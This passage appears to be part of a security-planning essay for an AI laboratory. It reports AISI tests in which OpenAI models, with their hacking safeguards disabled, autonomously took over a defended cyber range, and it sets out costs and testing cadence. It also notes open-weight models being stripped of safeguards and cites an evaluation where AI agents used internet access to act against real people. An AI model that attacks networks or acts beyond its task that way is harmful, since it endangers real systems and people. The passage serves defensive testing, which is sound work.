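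That network was small and weakly defended. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has separate directories for the corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The models start with a network connection but no account, and have to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI did not plant a route for them to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

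Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 runs for the newest model. According to Zorz, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so five hours wasn't typical. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The result is worrying for the laboratory because Zero Energy resembles its own plan. AISI notes that most organizations rely on cloud services and few run a network entirely on their own machines, but a cluster with its own directory and administrators' workstations is that kind of network.

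The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials in memory, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Nobody was monitoring the network. Monitoring could make a large difference if the defenders were as good as those in CISA's third assessment, but probably not if they were like those in the other two.

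AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public using the same models shouldn't get these results. This becomes less reassuring over time, because anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, the laboratory could face attackers using a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, without safeguards, within about a year.

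### How often to test

A cheap automated attacker can be run again whenever a network changes. If someone makes a mistake in a firewall rule on a random day, an annual test would find it after six months on average, and a weekly test after three or four days. At $168 a run, 52 weekly runs would cost $8,736 a year in model use. Staff time to examine the results would probably cost more.

The laboratory could run scans nightly, reachability analysis before every change and an AI attacker weekly. Human testers would still be useful once or twice a year, especially to try phone calls and other deception that a simulated network leaves out. Like OpenAI, AISI has used AI models to test its own systems. Its staff and several models spent two weeks looking for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform and found several real problems.

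The laboratory should also test on a copy of the network that has no route to the internet or the real checkpoints. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. A copy will differ from the real network in some details, so the laboratory still needs to run scans on the real one, along with occasional exercises run by people.

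Cheap attackers also let the laboratory measure how much a particular boundary helps. Comparing AISI's two ranges doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation, because Zero Energy differs from the older network in many other ways. The laboratory could run the same model on a copy of its own network, 20 times with the build runner connected to the cluster and 20 times without that connection, and compare how often the model reaches a dummy checkpoint and how long it takes. The 40 runs would cost about $6,700 at the same price.

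Surveys from companies that sell segmentation products are much weaker evidence. Organizations that buy these products may spend more on monitoring and staff, so fewer or smaller breaches among them wouldn't show that segmentation was the cause. The surveys also miss intrusions that respondents never detected.

### What a passed test leaves open

Reachability analysis can prove that no packet gets through, but only for the settings and device behavior in its model. Attack exercises provide weaker evidence. If an AI attacker fails in all 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% would take 299 failed runs and cost about $50,000, and the result wouldn't apply to a better attacker. A network like Zero Energy would have passed every test with GPT-5.6 Sol but failed every completed test with its successors. The laboratory should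 therefore repeat its tests when a much stronger model appears, even if its network hasn't changed.

Human testers run out of time, so they should also describe the routes they didn't finish. When the main phase of CISA's 2022 assessment ended, the team had a plausible plan for reaching a sensitive system but hadn't carried it out. Listing the system only as "not reached" would have been misleading. The organization being tested already ran regular penetration tests, and CISA's team had found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses. Its strong outer defenses did little to stop the team once two employees had opened a file.

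Testers are not allowed to try some routes. CISA's team at the federal agency moved into a partner organization through the trust between the agency's directory and the partner's, and CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test such paths because of ownership and legal agreements. For the laboratory, the untested route could go through a cloud provider or the contractor that runs its cooling.

Tests can also create new openings. CISA got into the third organization through a web shell that the defenders didn't know about, probably left by someone taking part in the organization's program for reporting vulnerabilities. The laboratory should have testers record every program and account they add, then have someone else check that the testers removed them all.
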